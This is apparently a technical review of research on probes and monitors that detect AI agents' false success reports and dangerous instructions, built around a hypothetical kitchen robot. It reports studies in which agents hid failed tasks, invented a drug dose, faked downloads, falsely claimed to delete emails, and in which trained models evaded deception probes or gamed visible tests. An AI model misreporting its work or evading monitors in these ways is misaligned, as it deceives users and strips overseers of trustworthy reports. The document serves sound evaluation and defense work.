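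There is independent evidence that other probes measure something that usually accompanies truth instead of truth itself. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They then inserted either "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually gave the wrong answer the higher honesty score. Seven of the eight other existing probes they tested had AUROCs below 0.4. The eighth had an AUROC of 0.956, but it got another of their tests entirely backwards.

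Their remedy, training partly on wrong answers the model was instructed to give, resembles mixed fitting. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but they had designed the data so that the probe would pass, so its success on the role-play comparison described earlier is better evidence. Passing several such tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will do well on others. On Gemma 4, a probe from Cooney and colleagues was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for confusions of this kind, yet scored 0.171 on the role-play comparison.

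Hollinsworth and colleagues built the same idea into most of the training data for their more successful probes. A conversation contains a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model replies "yes" or "no". The reply is false if it is "yes" after a false answer or "no" after a true one, so a probe has to use both the reply and the truth of the earlier answer to identify false replies.

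### Test data for the hob

Suppose engineers train the hob probe only on trials in which the burner ended up on or off as the owner asked and the robot reported its state honestly. The request, the burner's state and the robot's report match in every trial, so the probe could have learned to track any of the three and would still score perfectly on similar trials. If the robot then leaves the burner lit and reports "off", a probe that tracks the burner's state contradicts the report, but one that tracks the coming report agrees with it, and the monitor misses the kind of false report it is meant to catch.

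Trials in which the robot fails would distinguish these readings. The table gives the AUROC each kind of probe would have for "burner on" if it read its own target perfectly. The first two rows include failures on requests to turn the burner on and on requests to turn it off.

| Test cases | Reads the burner | Reads the request | Reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot fails and reports success | 1 | 0 | 0 |
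| The robot fails and admits it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The owner asks for "off" and the robot reports "off", but the burner is sometimes on | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is closest to real use because the request and the words stay the same and only the flame differs. Engineers could fit the test hob with a hidden valve that keeps the burner lit after the robot turns the knob to "off". The robot's movements would then be the same whether the burner stays on or goes out, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a clumsy attempt. The flame also has to be visible to the camera.

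Jayabahu gives a simple rule for how many trials such a test needs. If two labels agree in a share p of the trials, and the test needs at least n trials in which they disagree, then

N ≥ n / (1 − p).

Jayabahu uses n = 25 as a bare minimum. At the invented rate of one false report in 400 attempts, engineers would need about 10,000 ordinary attempts to get 25 cases where the burner and the report disagree. If the hidden valve makes every attempt fail and the robot misreports half of the failures, they would need 50. Both attempt counts are averages, and meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a precise AUROC. The maker would also need separate failures for training, because a mixed-fitted probe has to learn from some.

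Even with meter readings, a probe may not track the burner's actual state when the planner is mistaken about it. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about maths and film actors, then asked them separately whether they believed their answers. The models rejected some of their correct answers and endorsed some of their wrong ones. In all eight comparisons, a direction fitted only to the difference between correct and incorrect answers in one subject matched the model's own judgement, rather than correctness, when the two conflicted in the other subject. Lu kept only cases in which the model was fairly sure of its judgement, so the experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

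If steam causes the planner to classify a burner as off when it is on, a probe trained on meter readings may well output "off" too. The test set should therefore include images that the planner gets wrong when engineers ask about them separately, and the maker should report the probe's detection rate on these images as its own figure.

### Reading the kitchen instead of the robot

A probe might also learn which situations tend to produce false reports. Suppose engineers run 100 trials in steamy kitchens, where 40 reports are false, and 100 in clear ones, where four are. A probe that detects only steam would have an AUROC of 0.76 over all 200 trials. Within the steamy kitchens, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would give every report the same score. The probe could still serve as an environment guard, but it would not support a claim about dishonest reports.

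In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi found several versions of this problem when they tried to predict harmful actions before models took them. Their probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's next action reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained in one subject area and tested in another brought no gain in five of six combinations.

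Another of their monitors used the difference in activations between a fine-tuned version of Qwen and the original. It distinguished the two models perfectly, but this evidently didn't mean it could detect what a model was about to do. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action.

Fomin and colleagues also tested directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. Two versions of the scenario had indistinguishable activations until their text first differed. A probe can't predict an action that depends on information the model hasn't yet received. In the hob example, a probe therefore can't detect a jammed knob before the robot touches it, so the monitor has to run after the attempt. The effects of steering with the emotion directions also looked less specific when the researchers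 compared them with the effects of steering with directions for unrelated topics, such as cats and the weather.

More powerful detectors can also learn the situation. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to say whether they had just lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on one false claim of inability worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The researchers think the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Some of the labels were also doubtful, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them.

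### Choosing which directions to trust

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) offer a partial answer to these failures. They suspected that a probe often has access to a signal that would work in new settings, but gives too much weight to signals that work only in its training data. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a probe on role-played lies and tested it on reports of insider trading, direct denials of it, and deliberate underperformance.

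They found the activations' principal components, which are the independent directions along which the training examples vary most, and kept the top 100. Each example then becomes a list of 100 numbers, and a probe can use all of them or only a few. To select components, they repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC in the new setting. They still trained the probe's weights only on the role-play data, but chose the components using labeled examples from the new setting. In a more realistic version, a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and judged whether it was likely to carry over. This version used no examples from the new setting.

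| AUROC, from Yoo and Skapars | Insider-trading reports | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best selection for the insider-trading reports, but only 25% for underperformance. On the direct denials, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room to improve. Using labels to select eight to 15 components worked nearly as well as training probes directly on each new setting, so the training data contained a usable signal. These results come from one small model and one set of training data.

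When a probe works in one kitchen and fails in the next, the hob's maker could try this method. A component that mostly tracks mentions of gas would be a poor choice, but one that contrasts vague denials with specific details might also work in the second kitchen. The method doesn't remove perfect aliasing, though. If every training report is honest, a component that tracks "the burner is off" and one that tracks "I am about to say off" may have the same examples at the top and bottom of their lists, so the language model would have no basis for choosing between them.

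Failures made with the hidden valve would provide one. The maker could use some of these failures to choose the components, as Yoo and Skapars did with labels from the new setting. It would have to keep others for the final test, preferably from kitchens that weren't used to choose the components.

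## Monitors for software agents that conceal failed tasks

Software agents also give false reports when researchers break a task on purpose, as with the hidden valve. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models routine office tasks that they could not complete because a tool didn't work or a file was missing. All 11 often hid the failure. These agents have no bodies, but of the systems tested so far, they are the most similar to a robot that reports the hob is off when it isn't. Two research teams have since trained monitors on the activations of agents in the same kinds of task, and both also tried to make the agents' reports more honest.

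### Agents with broken tools

The benchmark has 200 tasks of five types. Guo and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if its final report implies success while the record of its actions shows failure. A judge model, GPT-5, read the reports and counted a made-up answer as honest if the agent gave any hint that the answer was made up.

| What was wrong, from Guo and colleagues | Tasks where the agent hid it, average of 11 models |
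|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | 62.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 53.6% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% |
| The file to download didn't exist | 60.7% |

In one case, an agent looked for a drug dose, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is better evidence of a knowing misreport than any of the robot studies provide, because the agent's own log records that it found no dose. In tasks where the file to download didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download 45% of the time on average.

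Ordinary details of the request greatly affected how often the agents hid failures. Three of the models hid 87.5% to 95% of failures when they had to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, but 47.5% to 72.5% when they could answer freely. They also reported a failed download more often if it was their only task. A robot asked to turn off the hob and then lock the back door might therefore fail to turn off the hob and report only that it locked the door. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems reduced the share of failures the three models hid from 64–83% to 25–50%.

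These models date from 2024 and 2025, but later ones do this too. *AgentDecept* describes Gemini 3.1 Pro using up its query quota before deleting any emails, then reporting that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

### A probe that reads several steps

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, built a monitor for such reports. They define an unfaithful report by two yes-or-no judgements, each scored 1 or 0. One is whether the record shows that the agent completed the task as required, and the other is whether the report claims that it did. The report is unfaithful when

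completed < claimed,

which happens only when the first is 0 and the second is 1. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because the record can't reveal what the agent intended. Their definition also covers undisclosed shortcuts. If an owner told a robot to check the hob with its camera and it reported "off" from memory, the report would be unfaithful even if the hob happened to be off.

They ran three open-weight models on the five types of impossible task and on four types of solvable task. This gave 3,210 labelled episodes: 940 unfaithful reports, 839 honest admissions of failure and 1,431 successes. The last two groups count as faithful. People, not a judge model, labelled the reports of failed tasks.

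The probes in earlier sections read one response or one moment. This one joins activations from three parts of the task into a single long list:

z = [h₁ ; m ; h_T].

h₁ comes from the first step, h_T from the step in which the agent reports, and m is a weighted average of the two or three steps before the report, with later steps counting more. If each step had one activation, and the last three before the report were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, then m = (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.9) / 6 ≈ 0.62. For the hob, h₁ would come from the owner's request, m from turning the knob and looking at the burner, and h_T from the moment before the planner writes its report. Xu and colleagues compressed z to at most 256 numbers and trained an ordinary linear probe on the result. To monitor a task in progress, they treat the current step as the last one.

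The probe's AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.934 on the three models. The best language-model judge reached 0.825 to 0.844, even though some of the judges could read the whole record. This comparison may overstate the probe's advantage. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) checked customer-service agents' claims against the database and found that no judge exceeded 0.65, because judges tended to trust confident language. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Xu and colleagues didn't test such a classifier, so it's unclear how much the activations add to what is already in the text.

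The mixture of tasks also makes detection easier. Every unfaithful report came from an impossible task, while 63% of the faithful ones came from solvable tasks. A probe that detected only whether the task was possible would rank every unfaithful report above every success and tie it with every honest failure, for an AUROC of 0.63 + 0.37/2, or about 0.82. The real probe's overall AUROC was 0.92. If the test set had the same mixture, the probe must have ranked unfaithful reports above honest failures about 79% of the time, even if it separated the successes perfectly. This suggests that the probe does detect something about the upcoming report, though less reliably than the overall AUROC implies.

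At an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 83% to 88% of unfaithful reports. Its false alarm rate on Qwen3-14B works out to about 15%. At those rates, if one robot report in 1,000 were unfaithful, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

The results on new kinds of task are more worrying for a robot maker. Xu and colleagues trained the probe without one type of task and then tested it on that type. On Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.902 for reading PDFs but 0.498 for finding information on the web, which is no better than guessing. Adding up to 36 labelled examples (four of each outcome under each of three system prompts) raised the web figure to 0.842. A probe trained on office tasks could therefore be useless for hobs until the maker adds examples of hob tasks, though it might not need many.

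### Making the agent check its own work

Xu and colleagues also used the probe's score to trigger corrections. When the score exceeds 0.5 during a task, the software interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether it obtained the evidence it needs and to disclose any failed tool or substitute source. The software then recomputes the score, and the agent resumes its task once the score falls below the threshold or after two rounds of checking. The software can interrupt the agent up to three times per task. A similar loop revises the final report at most twice before the user sees it.

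| Unfaithful reports, from Xu and colleagues | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, neutral prompt | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, told to be honest | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral prompt | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be honest | 33.1% | 9.8% |

On average, the loop cut the rate of unfaithful reports from 56.9% to 16.3%. This is a drop of 40.6 percentage points, or about 71%, though Xu and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 40.6%. People judged these outcomes too, so the evidence for the improvement doesn't depend on trusting the probe.

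However, they tested the loop only on impossible tasks, where an agent that always reported failure would have scored 0%, the best possible result. With the loop, the agents took fewer steps and finished 18% to 27% sooner, partly because they stopped trying earlier. Stopping early is sensible when a file doesn't exist, but the same loop might make a robot give up on a stiff knob, or report that it had failed to turn off a hob when it had succeeded. The experiment can't show how often this would happen. The hob's maker would need to run the loop on successful attempts as well and count how often it changes a true report into a false one.

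It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the probe. An instruction to be honest, without a probe, cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 73.6% to 33.1%. Xu and colleagues compared the loop with such instructions, but not with running the same check on every report. If that worked as well, a robot maker could leave out the probe and wouldn't have to argue that it works. The probe's advantage would then be speed, since scoring a step takes less than 0.2 milliseconds once the activations are available, while a check requires another call to the model.

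### Detection before the decisive step

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tried to predict a deceptive outcome before the agent's behaviour revealed it. They used Qwen3-14B and the same five types of impossible task, so every run failed and a monitor couldn't succeed by recognizing solvable tasks. Their training set had 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs, and their test set had 250 of each.

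For each run, they found the decisive step, the first at which the agent visibly commits to one outcome, for example by writing a fake file or admitting that the download failed. The detector uses only the steps before it. It averages the activations over those steps and compares the result with stored averages from the training runs, using a measure of distance that it learned in training:

score = distance from the honest runs − distance from the deceptive runs.

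If a new run is at a distance of 0.8 from the honest runs and 0.5 from the deceptive ones, its score is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

The AUROC was 89.4% with every step up to the decisive one included, and 90.4% when Li and colleagues removed the last seven of those steps. The increase doesn't mean that the signal is stronger earlier. Only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one have any left after the removal, so the second figure presumably comes from longer runs. All eight of their detectors, each trained with a different number of steps removed, scored higher on this test than on the one with every step included, which suggests that longer runs are easier to classify.

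A second experiment counted steps forward from the start of each run. The detectors' average AUROC was 51.2% after one step, close to guessing, so the request alone evidently wasn't enough to predict the outcome. The same detectors averaged 80.0% after ten steps. They could be picking up a growing tendency to deceive, or they could be picking up persistence. An agent that keeps trying after several errors may be more likely to invent an answer, and its persistence would be visible in its log. Li and colleagues don't compare their detectors with one that reads only the text of the same steps. They caution that their labels describe behaviour and that the signal is not direct evidence of an intention to deceive.

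In a kitchen, an early warning would let the robot act before the owner leaves. If the monitor's score is high after two failed attempts at the knob, the robot could call the owner back instead of trying a third time. A counter that triggers the same call after any two failed attempts is simpler, but it works only if something detects the failures.

### Steering towards honesty

Li and colleagues then steered the model in runs that the detector had flagged. For each task type, they subtracted the average activations of deceptive runs from those of honest runs. They averaged these differences to get a direction v, and added 2v to the activations at every layer while the model continued.

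The detector flagged 264 of the 500 test runs. Without steering, 216 of those would have been deceptive and 48 honest. Steering made 121 (56.0%) of the 216 deceptive runs honest, and another seven ended without a usable outcome. Li and colleagues also measured the harm to honest runs, which Xu and colleagues did not. Of the 48 honest runs, 35 stayed honest and 13 turned deceptive. Across all 500 runs, deceptive outcomes fell from 50% to 27%.

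Half of the test runs were deceptive by design, and the balance between help and harm depends heavily on that. Steering corrected 121 of the 250 deceptive runs and spoiled 13 of the 250 honest ones. If r is the share of runs that would be deceptive without steering, it does more good than harm only when

121r > 13(1 − r), or r > 13/134 ≈ 9.7%.

Steering would help a lot with an agent that hides four failures in five. If the agent hid only one failure in 100, steering would correct about five deceptive runs in every 1,000 failures and create about 51 new ones. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 48 honest runs, and steering could plausibly make anywhere from 15% to 42% of wrongly flagged runs deceptive. Even so, a maker can't leave steering on as a harmless precaution while improving the model, because the same setting could go from reducing false reports to causing them.

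In all of these honest runs, the agent admitted failure. Nobody has measured what this steering does to an agent that has succeeded and is about to report it truthfully. In the training data, honesty always meant admitting failure, so v may point partly towards "I couldn't do it" rather than honesty in general. Li and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the cause will take more targeted interventions. A simple test for a robot would be to have it turn off 1,000 hobs successfully, apply the steering each time, and count how often it tells the owner that the hob is still on.

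A direction that detects a concept well may not work well for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, in each model tested, the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. Steering usually worked better with directions closer to the difference between the model's average internal states with and without the concept, which is what Li and colleagues used. A safety case would need separate trials of the detector and the steering.

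### When a low score stops being evidence

If a manufacturer adopts the correction loop, a probe score below 0.5 on every report released to owners would be weak evidence in its safety case. The loop repeats the revisions until the score falls below 0.5, so a report can pass either because it has become honest or because it has merely stopped triggering the probe.

Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose the robot drafts 100 false reports, and the probe flags 90. After revision, 60 of the 90 are honest, 20 are false but no longer flagged, and 10 are false and still flagged. Including the 10 that the probe missed at first, the robot's owners receive 40 false reports. The probe flags only 10 of these, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 25%. An engineer who saw 10 flags and assumed the old rate would estimate that about 11 false reports remained.

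MCAIR's design may make this error more likely. Its probe reads the activations at the end of the model's input, before the model writes its answer. For a revised report, the software scores the call that produced the revision, and the input to that call includes a long list of instructions to be truthful. The score could fall because this input resembles the honest examples in the training data, regardless of what the model then writes.

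In two episodes described by Xu and colleagues, the score did not reliably show whether the agent's report was true. In the first, the agent had to download a particular document about the Human Genome Project. Its score was 0.99994, then fell to 0.025 after one check, and the loop ended. The agent then found a different document, wrote its note from it, and reported success. The score rose again, but the software had no revisions left and released the false report with a score of 0.89. In the second, the agent finally admitted that it could not get the document, yet its score was still 0.77. A rule against releasing reports with high scores would have blocked both the false report and the honest one.

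The evidence that steering worked for Li and colleagues is the change in what the agents did. The agents' activations also moved towards those of honest runs, but steering shifts the score directly, so that movement doesn't show that it worked.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses a stronger version of the problem, in which developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating. He reanalysed 266 published training runs of coding models trained alongside deception probes. In 67 of them, the probe's score was low on both the trained model's activations and the original model's activations when it read the same text. But 33 of those 67 failed a behavioural check because their programs passed the visible test much more often than the full set of tests. Correction during use doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't learn over time to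 evade the probe. The pressure is therefore weaker, but the loop still selects reports by their scores.

Hochberg proposes an independent monitor that plays no part in training the model or choosing between versions of it, and that tends to fail in different cases from the original monitor. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) takes a similar precaution. Its researchers train a model with a linear probe, then check the gains with a second measure that they kept out of the training. For the hob, the best independent check is again the power meter. Engineers could put meters on a sample of hobs and compare the readings with the reports that came out of the loop. If none of 299 randomly chosen reports were false, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of released reports are false.

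For tasks without a meter, the maker could keep a second monitor out of the loop, such as a camera judge or a program that compares the report with the log of tool calls. Another probe on the same activations would be a poor choice, because whatever lowered the first probe's score might also lower the second's. The engineers would have to measure the second monitor's detection rate on false reports that had already passed the loop, since those are the ones that remain. If they used this monitor to choose between ten versions of the correction prompt, they couldn't then cite its score for the winner as evidence, because they would have picked that version for its score.

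An easier option is to keep the probe's first score. The probe computed this score before anyone asked for a revision, so the probe's tested detection rate still applies to the draft. The robot could treat any report with a high first score as unconfirmed, even if later scores are low, and tell the owner so. But at a false alarm rate of 15%, about one in seven true reports would reach the owner with a warning.

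Independent verification may also discourage false reports. In Advani's data, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on airline and shop tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telephone support tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. Telephone support was the only domain with such a check, so something else about it may explain the difference. Advani recommends checking the environment directly wherever the stakes are high.

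### Household tasks described in text

Researchers have barely begun to extend this work from agents that handle files to agents that do physical tasks. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an agent in two text-only simulated worlds. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as cleaning a tomato and putting it on a shelf. In ScienceWorld, it does simple experiments, such as testing whether a material conducts electricity. The agent was a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

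These probes read whether the task is going well, which is a different question from whether a report is honest. The researchers first had to label each step. From a given step, they let the agent finish the task several times and averaged the results, so a step from which it usually succeeds gets a score near 1. They then compared the score with those of known successful and failing steps using conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often such labels are wrong. For example, suppose a new step scores 0.8, and four of 99 known failing steps scored at least that high. Then

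p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05.

This is below the limit of 0.1, so the step is unlike a typical failing one. If it also resembles the successful steps, the method labels it "success". Under the method's assumptions, at most 10% of failing steps get that label.

The probes were 60% to 95% accurate in ALFWorld, depending on the layer and the step. In ScienceWorld, they were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar tasks and 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones. Every figure for ALFWorld is a multiple of five, which suggests that each comes from about 20 test cases. With so few cases, a probe measured at 75% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Steering the agent once, at the third step, towards the activations of successful runs improved its results in ScienceWorld by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% for a more compute-intensive method that retrained the model.

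A robot maker could still use such a probe to catch false reports by comparing its reading with what the robot reports. If the probe reads "failing" and the robot reports that the hob is off, the monitor raises an alarm. The training labels come from outcomes, which engineers can measure. But in ALFWorld, the agent receives a text description of each action's result, whereas a planner in a real kitchen often has to infer the result from an image.

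## Probes that flag dangerous instructions, in a robot planner and in Gemini

A robot can report honestly and still cause a fire if it follows a dangerous instruction from its owner. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, trained a probe called PRISM to catch such instructions before a planner acts on them. Google developed similar probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Neither monitor measures honesty, but both are relevant to the hob case because their developers tested them on several kinds of data and the results differed drastically between them.

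### Two kinds of danger

Some instructions are openly dangerous, such as "ignite the curtain". Others use only harmless words, such as "place a metal fork in the microwave", but are dangerous because of what would physically happen. Wang and colleagues call the first kind content danger and the second physical danger. They asked whether language models represent the two differently.

They averaged a model's activations over safe instructions, over content dangers and over physical dangers. Subtracting the safe average from each of the other two gives two directions, u and v. The angle θ between them follows from

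cos θ = (u·v) / (|u| |v|).

Suppose a model has only two activations, and they average (1, 1) for safe instructions, (3, 1) for content danger and (2, 3) for physical danger. Subtracting the safe average from the other two gives u = (2, 0) for content danger and v = (1, 2) for physical danger. The cosine of the angle θ between them is about 0.45, so θ is about 63°. If θ were 0°, the two kinds of danger would shift the activations in the same direction.

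The researchers trained one probe to separate safe tasks from 113 content dangers and another to separate them from 187 physical dangers, then measured the angle between the two lists of weights. To find what angle chance would produce, they shuffled the 300 dangerous tasks into random groups of 113 and 187, trained two new probes, and repeated this 200 times. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, the random groups gave an average angle of 60.4°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°. Even random groups give a large angle because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples partly fits chance patterns in its sample. The real groups gave 76.3°, well above the angle from any random split. The angles on three larger models were 72° to 74°, but the researchers did not complete the random splits for those models.

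The test shows that the two groups differ, but physics may not be the reason. A rule based on 25 keywords sorted the dangerous tasks into the two groups, so unlike random groups, they differ in vocabulary by design. A fairer comparison would split the tasks by unrelated words, such as names of rooms, and check whether the angle was still smaller than 76°.

Another of the paper's results has the same weakness. A probe trained only on content danger caught just 20% to 33% of physical dangers. But the physical dangers are the tasks without the keywords, so a probe that had merely learned the keywords would fail on them too. (It flagged no safe tasks, so a lower threshold might also have caught more.)

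PRISM is an ordinary linear probe that reads one layer at the last token of the instruction. It doesn't use the two directions, and its training data include both kinds of danger. On 600 household tasks, half of them dangerous, it classified 86.2% to 87.7% correctly, depending on the size of the Qwen model. It wrongly flagged 11.7% to 13.7% of safe tasks and caught about 80% of physical dangers.

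An alternative is to ask the same model whether the task is safe. As a judge, the 3B model caught 86.6% of physical dangers, more than PRISM did at its threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 27.3% of safe tasks. With its threshold lowered to about 0.03, PRISM had the same false alarm rate as the judge and caught 91.4% of the dangers. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the probe's main advantage here is that engineers can choose its threshold.

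### What counting words can achieve

A classifier that only counts the words in the instruction reaches 79.8% on the same 600 tasks. Guessing would get 50%, so word counts achieve about four-fifths of PRISM's improvement over guessing without reading any activations. This doesn't prove that PRISM relies on the same clues, but its score of 87% is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond them.

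Removing alarming words isn't enough to fix the test. One version of the paper reports 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 pairs of safe and risky instructions that avoid words such as "burn" and "shock". The pairs came from ten families of risk, such as metal in microwaves. When the researchers tested the probe on a pair, they excluded both of its instructions from training but kept other pairs from the same family. The probe could therefore have identified risky instructions from the word "metal" as easily as from "burn".

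The revised paper has a stricter test, with instructions balanced so that single words no longer favour either answer. These four invented instructions show how that can work:

- Put the tea towel on the lit burner. (dangerous)
- Put the tea towel on the plastic tray. (safe)
- Put the hot pan on the lit burner. (safe)
- Put the hot pan on the plastic tray. (dangerous)

The towel, the pan, the burner and the tray each appear in one safe instruction and one dangerous one, so only the combination of objects determines whether an instruction is dangerous.

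| Test | Word counts | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original 600 tasks, accuracy | 79.8% | 86.2–87.7% |
| Balanced instructions, related ones in training, AUROC | 0.497 | 0.905 |
| Balanced instructions, whole groups left out of training, AUROC | 0.254 | 0.718 |

In the second row, word counts fall to chance while PRISM stays above it, so the activations contain information about combinations that a list of words lacks. The third row is closer to real use, because owners will ask robots for things unlike anything in the training data. PRISM's AUROC drops to 0.718 in that row.

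Word counts score far below 0.5 in that row because of the balancing. For example, if "towel" appears in ten dangerous and ten safe instructions, and the held-out group contains six of the dangerous ones and two of the safe ones, the training data have four dangerous instructions with "towel" and eight safe ones. A word counter then learns to associate "towel" with safety and misclassifies most of the held-out instructions that contain it. A control whose labels had nothing to do with physics scored 0.398 for the same reason, so 0.398 is a fairer baseline for PRISM than 0.5. PRISM evidently detects something beyond vocabulary.

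It doesn't read it well enough to guard a kitchen alone. In a comparison with other monitors, PRISM wrongly flagged 34.9% of safe instructions and missed 31.0% of dangerous ones. Judges built on Qwen models flagged 71% to 89% of the safe instructions, although they missed fewer textbook hazards. A dedicated guard model, Qwen3Guard, missed 72% of the dangerous ones. PRISM had the best balance of the monitors tested, but an owner who gave 50 safe instructions a day would face about 17 false alarms, compared with seven at the rate measured on the original tasks. (Whether any safety function could miss three dangers in ten depends on the failure rates that standards require.)

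Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had already found this shortcut in probes for harmful chatbot requests. Their probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but caught only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two unfamiliar collections. A classifier based on words and short word sequences usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar data. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. Rewording these versions removed most of the false alarms, so the probes had partly learned how harmful requests are phrased. They had also learned trigger words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of questions such as "How to kill a Python process". A robot's probe with the same flaw might block an owner's order to "kill the heat under the pan",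 even though obeying it would be safe.

### Dangers that the instruction leaves out

Even a perfect reading of the instruction would miss many household dangers. PRISM receives no camera images, no information about the state of objects and no record of what the robot has done so far. "Turn on the front left burner" is safe unless a tea towel is lying on the burner, and "Heat up my lunch" is safe unless the lunch is wrapped in foil. PRISM would give each instruction the same score whether or not the danger was present, so no threshold could separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

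*EMBGuard* (2026) notes that risk comes from how an action interacts with hazards in the scene. It describes a separate guard model that receives an image of the scene and the robot's proposed action, judges whether the action would be dangerous, and explains why. Such a guard could in principle detect the towel, but if it used the same camera as the robot, it would also miss hazards the camera can't see, as when steam hides a burner.

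A maker could therefore use PRISM to support a claim about requests that are dangerous in almost any kitchen, such as microwaving a fork, but not about requests that are dangerous only in a particular kitchen at a particular moment. Those may well be most of the dangerous requests involving a hob.

### One harmful request in a very long input

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested their probes in a more useful way. Before reporting any results, they list nine kinds of error and show whether they used the data for each to train the probes, to choose the threshold, or only in the final test. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's request. The findings informed monitors that now run in public versions of Gemini.

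The table leaves out tests with requests that testers had disguised, some of which got past every monitor. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the request.

| Error, from Kramár and colleagues | Linear probe | Attention probe | New probe | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
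| False alarms: harmless conversations about security | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| False alarms: very long harmless inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses: short harmful requests | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses: conversations that turn harmful | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses: harmful requests in very long inputs | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |

The first two probes did fairly well on short requests. But the linear probe missed almost all harmful requests in very long inputs, where they were surrounded by whole code repositories. It averages its score over all tokens, so the rest of the input dilutes the request's effect, just as a robot's description of its route diluted a lie about the hob. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In an input of that size, a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of the tokens being averaged.

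An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns which ones to give more weight. That works until the input gets too long. Suppose each token of a harmful request gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. A 100-token request then has 99% of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 10% among 900,000.

One remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the input instead of an average. Extra tokens can't dilute a maximum, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score by accident, and these accidents are independent, an input of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one and an input of 900,000 has a 59% chance. MultiMax is one version of this method. One variant caught every harmful request in the long inputs but flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

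The new probe in the table slides a window of ten tokens along the input, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out. The design cut misses on long harmful inputs to 3.03%, with a false alarm rate of 1.23%, although the probe was trained only on short data. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long harmful inputs, so 3.03% probably means seven misses, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

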